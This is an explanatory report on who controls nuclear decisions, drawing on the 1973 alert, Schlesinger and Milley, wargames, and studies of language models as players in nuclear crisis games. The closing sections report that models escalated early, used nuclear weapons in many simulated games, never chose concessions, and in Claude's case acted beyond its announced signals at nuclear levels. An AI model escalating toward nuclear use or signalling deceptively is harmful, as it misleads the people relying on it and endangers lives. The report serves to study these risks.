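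Pakistan has since concentrated military advice further. In July 2026 General Syed Aamer Raza became the first head of the new National Strategic Command and met Munir (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office*, 2026). The August bills on Munir's powers were not on the National Assembly's main agenda, and the cabinet approved them only on the morning of the vote, according to *পাকিস্তানের সামরিক কমান্ডে বড় রদবদল, নেপথ্যে কী?* (2026), the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin's version of an Al Jazeera explainer.

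The new structure might correct one fault of the Kargil planning, which left out the air force and navy, because the army chief now commands both. But an officer from either service who doubted a plan would now be objecting to his own commander.

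## What have advisors done when they distrusted the leader or the leader was absent?

Nawaz Sharif learned what his generals had done at Kargil only afterward. President Richard Nixon seems to have been in a similar position on the morning of 25 October 1973, when his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told him that his advisors had put American forces around the world on alert overnight. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Pentagon's official history of the period, reconstructs the night from telephone transcripts, notes and later interviews. Nixon's advisors escalated, whereas people usually imagine advisors in this position restraining a dangerous leader.

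### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October. By the 24th Israel had nearly encircled an Egyptian army, despite a ceasefire that Henry Kissinger had negotiated in Moscow. Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser. At 9:35 that evening Ambassador Dobrynin read him a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that Moscow might act alone if Washington refused.

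Nixon was in a bad state. Four days earlier he had forced out the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and members of Congress were calling for his impeachment. That evening he had told Kissinger by telephone that his enemies wanted to kill him and might succeed. When Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake the president, Haig said no. At 10:20 Haig said that Nixon had to be part of everything they did, but when Kissinger asked again about waking him, Haig ignored the question. Haig persuaded Kissinger to hold the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department, which made it easier to present the group's decisions as the president's.

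Seven officials took part, including Kissinger, Haig, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, CIA director William Colby and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. One of Kissinger's staff later joked that the main participants were "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger". None of the seven held elected office. The vice president had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor, Gerald Ford.

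They knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, which might free the planes to carry troops. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA briefings also pointed to a Soviet ship suspected of taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. The official history's account of the meeting does not mention the ship.

Kissinger thought Moscow was exploiting Watergate and would not have challenged "a functioning president". But he had privately told the Israelis that Washington would not protest much if they fought on past the ceasefire deadline. Schlesinger had not known this the day before. Kissinger, who was leading the discussion of Moscow's motives, therefore had the best reason to think that Moscow felt cheated, but he mentioned this as only one of several possibilities.

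At 11:41 p.m. Moorer, at Schlesinger's direction, ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The group then moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division. Kissinger suggested telling Israel to attack the trapped Egyptian army if Soviet troops could get in, but Moorer objected that this would give Moscow an excuse to intervene. At 5:40 a.m. a reply went to Brezhnev in Nixon's name that warned of "incalculable consequences".

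Nixon, however, wrote in his memoirs (quoted by the Nixon Foundation, 2014) that he had told Haig to hold the meeting and wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert". He told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert shortly after midnight, but Moorer had sent the order before midnight. Schlesinger recalled Haig leaving the meeting from time to time and returning with the president's answers. According to the official history, either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered. Nixon probably slept through the decision, but the transcripts prove only that nobody had woken him by 10:20.

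Schlesinger could reasonably claim that he was acting within his authority, because the defense secretary is in the chain of command and raising an alert is different from ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The letter is harder to defend, because it threatened a nuclear-armed rival in the name of a president who had apparently not read it.

### How Moscow read the alert

Brezhnev had himself added the threat to act alone, as a bluff, and his government had no serious plans to intervene, so the alert probably didn't prevent anything. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in response, but he refused, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." If he had taken their advice, each government would have been reacting to preparations that the other had meant as a warning.

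Soviet documents suggest that the Kremlin had rather more than the dim understanding of Watergate described in the official history. Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, described the alert as an attempt to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Nixon's worsening position at home. He recommended publicly demanding an explanation under a 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war. Four days after the alert, Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, told Brezhnev that impeachment had become a more realistic threat and that Nixon wanted a distraction.

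The Americans thought Moscow was taking advantage of Watergate, while Soviet officials thought Washington was trying to hide the scandal. Neither Soviet document suggests that anyone in Moscow suspected the president had been asleep. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises the historian Sergey Radchenko's view that the Soviet side of the affair was simply bad crisis management. Andropov's letter gives this view some support, because he warned Brezhnev that he was exhausting himself by working almost round the clock.

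Nixon then made matters worse by boasting to reporters about how firmly he had answered Brezhnev. Kissinger phoned Haig, called Nixon a "crazy bastard," and asked Haig to telephone Dobrynin in the president's name and explain that Nixon had not really meant it. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Soviets increasingly treated Kissinger and Schlesinger as more credible than the president. This helped calm the crisis, but it would have been dangerous if Nixon had later needed Moscow to believe a warning.

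### Nixon's drinking and Schlesinger's instruction

There is good evidence that Nixon was sometimes too drunk to work. On 11 October 1973, two weeks before the alert, Kissinger asked an aide to put off a call from the British prime minister because Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last spoke to him, according to a transcript reported by CBS News.

In April 1969, North Korea shot down an American spy plane. According to a story published decades later, a drunken Nixon then ordered a nuclear strike, and Kissinger persuaded the Joint Chiefs to wait until Nixon was sober. The story depends on what a CIA official reportedly told other people. It is hearsay without a record of the order or an account from someone who received it.

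The evidence is better for an instruction that Schlesinger said he gave in the summer of 1974, as Nixon was about to lose office. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes him as telling General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order had to come to Schlesinger immediately. In the version TIME repeats, nuclear orders needed clearance from Schlesinger or Kissinger.

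The story came out within weeks. Pearls and Irritations quotes a Washington Post report of 22 August 1974, and the historian Gil Troy suspected that Schlesinger was its source. Another chapter of the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* confirms that he told journalists the story at a lunch. Ford, by then president, was furious at the suggestion that officers might have obeyed an illegal order. In a 1991 interview, Schlesinger said that orders arriving by any other route were to come to him and "not to be acted upon".

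History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* calls the story untrue because every version leads back to Schlesinger and no document or other official supports him. Moorer and a general were scornful when interviewed years later, but they were reacting to a bland message about loyalty that Schlesinger had sent to commanders on 9 August, and they might never have heard of a private conversation with Brown. The lack of documents is also weak evidence, since a spoken instruction to one man need not leave a record.

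*Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the OSD Historical Office's official history, accepts in its last chapter that Schlesinger arranged to vet Nixon's orders. This adds little evidence, because for the episode it cites only Schlesinger's interview, Ford's memoir and an earlier Pentagon history. Taylor quotes Brown as saying that the normal process would stop a president from getting an order to troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, which sounds more like a reason why no special instruction was needed.

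Schlesinger probably did give Brown an instruction like this. It largely restated the rules for ordinary military orders, which already pass through the defense secretary, but for nuclear orders it would have given Schlesinger a veto that no law provided. Nobody has shown that the instruction reached the officers who would have handled a launch, and Nixon is not known to have given an order that would have tested it.

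### Milley's calls and his meeting, 2020–21

General Mark Milley twice called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) reports that *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described the calls as secret and said that Milley had promised to warn Li before an American attack.

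Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021) contains Milley's own account, which he gave to the Senate that September. He said intelligence had shown that China was worried about an American attack, and that he was certain Trump did not intend one. He made the first call on 30 October 2020 at Defense Secretary Mark Esper's direction, with eight other people taking part. China asked for the second call, which took place on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Eleven people joined that call, and Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it soon afterwards.

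So many people were on the line that the calls were hardly secret inside the government. Milley's promise to call Li before any war is harder to judge. He told a House committee that he would not "tip off any enemy" about an actual plan, according to Task & Purpose (2021). He may have meant to assure Li that no surprise was coming, rather than to offer to betray an operation. Still, a Chinese general could have taken the promise as a sign that the American military did not trust its president.

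Later on 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley replied that the president was the launch authority but "doesn't launch them alone". He said he himself was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health. He then gathered officers to review the launch procedures. According to Woodward and Costa, as described by PolitiFact, he told them that only the president could give the order but that he himself had to be involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) called the meeting a reminder of long-established procedures. In a memo to Congress, Milley denied trying to "change or influence the process" (CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications Between Trump's Defense Department* (2021)).

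Senator Marco Rubio wrote to President Joe Biden that Milley should be fired for undermining civilian control of the military. Christopher Miller, acting defense secretary in January 2021, said he had not authorized the second call. Milley had testified only that he coordinated the call with Miller's staff and briefed Miller afterward, so both statements could be true.

The critics have a stronger case about the meeting than about the calls. The chairman only advises in a launch conference, so if the officers left thinking they should hold an order until Milley had spoken, he had in practice added a condition to the president's authority. It is unclear from the public accounts whether they understood him that way or thought he was only reminding them whom to telephone, which would not have added a condition.

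### The trouble with informal checks

The argument for acting as Schlesinger said he did is that a nuclear order from a drunk or unstable president could kill millions of people within an hour, and breaking a rule of procedure to prevent it would do little harm by comparison. But the benefit remains hypothetical, because no such order is known to have been given in the cases with decent records.

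The drawbacks are easier to find. Voters can't remove a general who quietly decides which orders to delay, and Congress can't oversee an arrangement it doesn't know about. Officials who can act without a president may also use that freedom to escalate, as the group did in 1973. An adversary may then have trouble telling whose threats and promises count. Its leaders may take a warning less seriously if they conclude that American officers might block an order, or be tempted to strike first if they conclude that the president is out of control.

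### What an officer may refuse

American military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and presumes that an order is lawful. An officer who refuses an order risks a court martial if a judge later finds that it was lawful. An officer must refuse an order that is plainly illegal, such as one to kill civilians for its own sake. Doubts about whether a strike is wise, or whether the president is sane, do not justify refusal. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

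Nuclear orders must comply with the law of armed conflict. An attack has to serve a military purpose, aim at military targets, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Military lawyers check the prepared war plans against these rules, so an officer would have trouble calling a plan from the president's book illegal merely because of its targets.

The lawyers cannot review in advance the circumstances in which a president might choose a plan. A sudden strike on a country that posed no threat would be the clearest case for refusal, and a reply to a nuclear attack would be among the weakest. Only the few senior officers on the launch conference would know enough to tell these cases apart. A missile crew can check that a coded message is genuine, but the message does not include the president's reasons for sending it.

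General Kehler, the former Strategic Command chief, told senators in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. Asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. A president could try to dismiss the objector and give the order to the next in line, so refusing might only delay it. Even telling troops that they can refuse illegal orders has become contentious. When six Democratic members of Congress did so in November 2025, Trump accused them of sedition.

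### Requiring a second person's consent

Several proposals would replace these improvised checks with legal ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists has suggested requiring the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016, and introduced again in 2025, would bar first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it.

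Opponents often object that there would be no time to find a second person while missiles were in the air. This is a serious problem for a rule covering every launch, but much less so for rules limited to first use. Critics also argue that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and that Congress cannot give the speaker, a legislator, a veto over military orders. Some worry that allies who rely on American nuclear protection would trust it less if a second official could block a launch.

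The second person may also not be very independent. A president can dismiss a defense secretary or attorney general who refuses to sign, and would probably have chosen both for their loyalty. Even Khrushchev's Presidium, which could outvote him, approved the Cuban missile plan. The vice president and the speaker could refuse more easily because the president cannot fire them, but they are harder to reach quickly and may know little about the crisis.

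None of these proposals has become law, and the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still describes sole authority. A consent rule would not have covered the 1973 alert, because nobody ordered the use of a weapon. If the group had wanted to go further that night, a rule requiring the vice president's agreement could not have been met, because there was no vice president.

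## What do wargames with expert players show about teams and nuclear use?

General Kehler could not tell senators what would happen if he questioned a nuclear order. Governments and researchers try to answer such questions with wargames, exercises in which people play decision-makers in an invented conflict. Officials mostly refused to use nuclear weapons in the American crisis games of the 1960s, but the players' decisions in a 1983 Pentagon game reportedly led to half a billion simulated deaths.

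### How a crisis game runs

The designers write a scenario that forces the players to make a drastic decision. They put the players into teams in separate rooms, usually Blue for the United States and Red for its adversary. Each team argues about what to do and submits a move. A control group decides what happens as a result and gives each team an update, which may be incomplete or false. The teams then move again. Afterwards, the players explain their choices in a debrief.

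The economist Thomas Schelling devised a game of this kind in September 1961, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall went up. According to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), two teams of about four people from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department played four moves over four days. The control group used its own judgment to decide the results, a method called free adjudication. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, says there was some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, and both sides thought they had won.

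Other games are very large. Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, involved more than 13,500 people and cost $250 million, according to Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*.

### Schelling's cautious players

Thomas Schelling expected scenarios that took players to the brink of nuclear war to be easy to write. He helped run one early game to study what would happen at Strategic Air Command headquarters, because he assumed the war would go nuclear almost at once. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling* (1986), he recalled that after many games "nothing much ever happened" there.

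The scenarios often began with an uprising in East Germany, which drew in Soviet troops and cut off the Western garrisons in Berlin. Each team then tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. The control group fed both teams false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling thought senior American officials were too cautious to do anything in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and that they expected the Soviets to be just as careful. The players also believed that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, so the Soviet team preferred to send East German troops.

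Schelling was speaking more than twenty years later, but records from the time support him. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the declassified files of 26 American games played between 1958 and 1972, many of them with senior officials and officers. The players rarely chose to use nuclear weapons, and they often explained why in the debriefs.

By Pauly's count, reported by Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, concern for their country's reputation in eight, ethical objections in three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Fear of retaliation was the only reason given in five games, so it was apparently enough by itself.

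Ludvik disputes about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions. He also points out that a refusal to use nuclear weapons means little unless readers know how tempting the scenario was. Pauly's appendix describes the first game only as a crisis in Poland, and if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, nobody would have expected the United States to use nuclear weapons. Another game, DETEX, is better evidence because its designers made small nuclear weapons look attractive and fairly safe to use, but the players still could not see how bombing would deter further attacks.

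Ludvik concludes from the counts that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear use. This conclusion may be too strong, because officials might not mention their moral feelings in front of colleagues and might talk about retaliation because it sounds more professional.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) makes a similar argument about two 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The mathematicians built an abstract game, and the social scientists built a realistic one in which players acted as governments. Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union started by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries.

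Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. One participant wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in the classroom became cautious when they had to make the decisions. The article attributes this restraint to the game's realism. That is plausible, but mathematicians and social scientists may also have thought about war differently before the game.

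The results of wargames seem to depend on who plays. Pauly found that officials who played them were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

### Proud Prophet

The 1983 game, Proud Prophet, appears to contradict Schelling's conclusion that such officials would not escalate. Schelling proposed the game and directed its control group. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College, describes it in detail. Several hundred people from the armed services, the CIA and the State Department took part. The Red team followed Soviet war plans as American specialists understood them, and the Blue team followed NATO's doctrine and a modified version of the actual American nuclear war plan.

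In this account, the war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, then the West German capital. Soviet forces attacked across the border and later used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Blue fired small nuclear artillery shells. Red replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons and then to strikes on military targets that also hit cities. The two sides had a hotline, but neither believed what the other said over it. Blue finally ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

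The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings. Most of the story therefore comes from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, Paul Bracken, an insider who chronicled it, and William Langewiesche, a magazine writer. War Room relies on an interview Karber gave in 2022, nearly forty years after the game. Karber and Bracken are also the sources for the claim that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly made Blue's final decisions through stand-ins. Both men were in a position to know, but the sequence of strikes and the half a billion deaths cannot be confirmed from the public record.

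War Room's version is also inconsistent. It describes strikes on a naval base and an air base in the Kaliningrad region, then says that the European part of the Soviet Union was still untouched. A line quoted from the after-action report is more reliable and is probably the most useful finding. According to the report, signals that one side thought "simple and clear" were hard for the other to understand, "even in a game".

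According to Bracken, Weinberger and the chairman were so alarmed that they abandoned several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. If so, this mostly changed how they thought about war plans, because NATO officially kept the option of using nuclear weapons first for the rest of the Cold War.

Proud Prophet is one example of a limited nuclear war escalating, though retellings often present it as proof that such a war cannot stay limited. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) argues that escalation would have no natural stopping point. But Americans played the Soviet side in the game, so when Red answered a limited strike with a much larger one, it showed what American specialists thought Moscow would do. Schelling's earlier games have the same problem, because cautious Americans played the Soviets as cautious too.

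The two sets of games also gave players different jobs. Schelling's Berlin players had to manage a crisis and could improvise. In 1983 the war started early in play, and the players' job was to test existing plans. NATO's plan went from conventional defence to deliberate escalation and then to a general nuclear attack, so a team that followed it and kept losing would eventually launch that attack.

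### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Researchers cannot tell from a single game which part of a scenario caused the result. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer dealt with this by running the same game many times with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that she usually puts people in groups of four to six and has them take roles such as head of state or finance minister. At that size, 580 players would make between 97 and 145 teams. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) describes the players as leaders from government, the military, business and universities in several countries.

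Each team advised an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers told some teams that the computer network controlling their nuclear forces had a weakness the enemy might use. They gave other teams a secret way into the enemy's nuclear control network. The remaining teams had both or neither.

Schneider and colleagues found no sign of an immediate rush to fire nuclear weapons among teams that doubted their own networks. Many strategists had feared that a government in that position would fire its weapons before it lost the ability to use them. Schneider and colleagues worried more about the teams that could hack the enemy, because confidence in the hack encouraged aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. A government under such an attack might use its weapons before losing them, even if the attacker did not intend to start a nuclear war.

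Weaknesses in a team's own network had a slower and less obvious effect. They encouraged players to let commanders launch without further approval, or to automate part of the process. Either step would make it harder for an enemy to paralyse the country's forces, but would also make an accidental launch more likely and leave fewer people able to object.

These results fit Kahneman and Renshon's warning about overconfidence, and they are better evidence than a single dramatic game. But the players were a mixed group, and many had probably never advised a head of government. The question also remains open. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider's 2026 follow-up, still describes the field as full of contradictory assumptions. Researchers at Stanford have also used a crisis game to compare human experts with language models.

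### Deputies and principals

In *The Bomb* (2020), Fred Kaplan describes a National Security Council game from late in Barack Obama's presidency, in which two groups from the U.S. government faced the same scenario and disagreed. In the scenario, Russia had invaded a Baltic country, was losing the conventional war to NATO, and had fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces to stop them.

The deputies, officials one rank below the cabinet, played first. Colin Kahl, Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued that the first nuclear attack since 1945 would turn the whole world against Russia, and that the United States would waste this advantage if it responded with a nuclear weapon. The deputies agreed to keep fighting with conventional weapons and isolate Russia diplomatically.

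The principals, who included cabinet members, played later. Ash Carter, the defense secretary, insisted that the United States had to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own or its allies would stop trusting it. The group then had trouble finding a target. A strike on the invading troops would have killed the Baltic civilians NATO was defending, and a strike on Russia might have provoked a strike on the United States. The principals chose Belarus, which had taken no part in the invasion.

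Kaplan's account seems to rest on interviews, and the government has not released a record of either session. If it is accurate, it fits Jost and colleagues' advisor model, since both groups faced the same scenario and served the same president. It also shows how a group can choose a kind of response before checking whether it has a sensible way to carry it out.

Either rank or personality could explain why the senior group was more hawkish. Senior people may favor harsher responses, perhaps because they have to face the allies afterwards. The groups also had different members, and one persuasive speaker may have decided the outcome in each. If Carter and Kahl had swapped meetings, the results might have been reversed. Separating the two explanations would require running the same scenario with many groups of each kind, which would be difficult because there are few cabinet-level groups.

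Neither group was making the final decision. Carter's argument about allies resembles the one Kennedy overruled when he traded away the missiles in Turkey.

### How much to trust a game

Players know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless, because they are curious or want the exercise to be interesting. It could also make them more careful than they would be in a real war, because they are neither frightened nor angry and their colleagues are watching. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed how realistic the games were. His remark is good evidence that the arguments felt similar, but it does not show that players make the same choices as presidents.

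Designers also have a lot of control over the result. The Washington think tank CSIS (2024) gave players the role of operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use. It minimized political considerations and did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use was. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article from the same year, argues that although no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, they get used in scenarios because the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of giving the order. It recommends that designers include this difficulty.

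Readers can easily miss such limits. In 1964 Robert Levine, an analyst at RAND, warned that people would mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion if the write-up presented it as one. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes the exchange of papers that followed between Levine, Schelling and a colleague, William Jones. Levine republished the papers 27 years later because he thought the issues had hardly changed.

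Schelling's best-known defence of games was that no one, however clever, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". An opponent in another room can think of them. He told GBH about a game with American, British, French and German players, whose governments had agreed in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis, hoping to save time. The players spent two and a half days having the same arguments as before, except that they now argued about which stage they were in. The game could reveal this problem whether or not the players were as frightened as real ministers would be.

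Some defenders go further and say that games can predict events. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, cites the Pentagon's games on Vietnam in the 1960s, which kept reaching similar results with different players and scenarios. In 1962 the Red team said it meant to win "even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. This was impressive foresight, though people tend to remember the games that turned out to be right. The games also did not stop the United States from sending troops.

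Running a game many times is the most convincing way to address the problem of small samples. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish games that explore a new problem from games that are played many times to support an inference. Schneider's game is of the second kind, as is SIGNAL, an experimental platform that Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used to test whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make players more willing to use them. Such games usually need simpler scenarios and players who are easier to recruit, so they lose some of the realism and seniority that made Schelling's games interesting.

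Two recent games are more useful for showing what teams did before anyone considered firing a weapon. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) reports on a workshop at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, where the Blue and Green teams had no agreed framework for drawing up courses of action beyond a concept from 2006. Real advisors who began a crisis in that position would spend some of their time working out how to produce options.

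In the other game, Russia attacked a NATO country. The man who played Putin later wrote that his team had persuaded the United States not to defend Europe by flattering President Trump and threatening nuclear war. No nuclear weapons exploded in the game, so a researcher who counted only explosions would record it as a success for restraint and miss the reported effect of the threat.

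## How do language models behave as players or advisors in nuclear crisis games?

In 2024, the Stanford researchers who gave a crisis game to human experts also gave it to language models, AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other researchers have since tested newer models on nuclear crises. In some experiments the model plays a head of government and its choice takes effect. In others it only recommends, which is closer to an advisor's role. The results look contradictory at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in three studies published in 2026. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in one study and in nearly every run of another.

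### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

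All five models tested escalated early on, even when the game began without any conflict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every thousand actions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. Its output for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it," after a remark that many countries have nuclear weapons.

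*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, compared language models with human players in a crisis game. 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They had 21 possible actions over two moves, none of them nuclear. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams of six. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the humans did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not match the humans more closely by this measure.

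The simulated debates were poor. The advisors made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss their way to an agreement, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. In contrast, Jost and colleagues found that swapping doves for hawks changed decisions among real officials. The simulation behaved more like one advisor speaking under six names, so it could not have supplied the authentic dissent that helped groups in Nemeth's experiments.

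These models are now obsolete, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions. The 2024 results are mainly useful as the starting point for later work.

### Three models as nuclear-armed leaders

*AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes the most detailed nuclear game so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival countries. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has a young, image-conscious president and more warheads, and the other has an unpredictable premier and a larger army.

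On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both countries moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. In general, the country that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

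Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, compared with about three quarters for the other two models. When the stakes were low, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its signals. But when it chose a nuclear demonstration or something more serious, it went further than it had announced in at least 60 per cent of cases. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adjust to it.

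The table shows how far each model went, as a share of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two).

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

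The second row somewhat overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The list of actions ranks a threat to destroy cities above a small nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat still counts as having passed the level of tactical use. But Payne counted only three times when such a threat came before any nuclear use.

Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising that action by one to three steps, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars happened this way. In one it had chosen a final warning, and in the other a series of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A few of the paper's footnotes contradict its main text by stating that GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war. Only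 Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a game in which the instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

### Deadlines and unused concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and 100 per cent with one. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving tactical weapons forward, while with a deadline it typically went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities.

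Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines. According to one, survival required "decisive nuclear action", and according to another, all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that becomes more aggressive after reading such a storyline may be responding to it rather than to the deadline.

A contest over mineral deposits is better evidence, because its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of one such game, wrote that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and launched a tactical nuclear strike that won the game. This still differs from the time pressure that Kennedy's advisors felt, because the model presumably had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first. But it would get no later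 chance to recover, so it had less reason to hold back.

No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, which started with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took, in about 7 per cent of choices, was to return to the pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make models less likely to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

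The rules are probably part of the reason. A country that acted less forcefully than its opponent lost territory, and several scenarios included a warning that backing down would drive away its allies or invite new challengers. The game also had no private channel and no way to propose an exchange, so a player had to either press on or give something up without getting anything in return. None of the 30 available actions would have allowed Kennedy's secret promise about the missiles in Turkey.

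The rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself in another scenario with the same scoring, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn.

Payne had no human comparison group. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but he is comparing a game with real crises. People playing the same game for territory might have used nuclear weapons too, even though officials in the American games of the 1960s rarely did. Each model also decides alone, so the results are about leaders without advisors, although *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), his account for general readers, includes a picture captioned "President Kennedy and his robot ExComm".

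### Asking a model for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models as advisors in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend what a particular country should do. Half the scenarios are about escalation, and the others cover arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country being advised and asked every question five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

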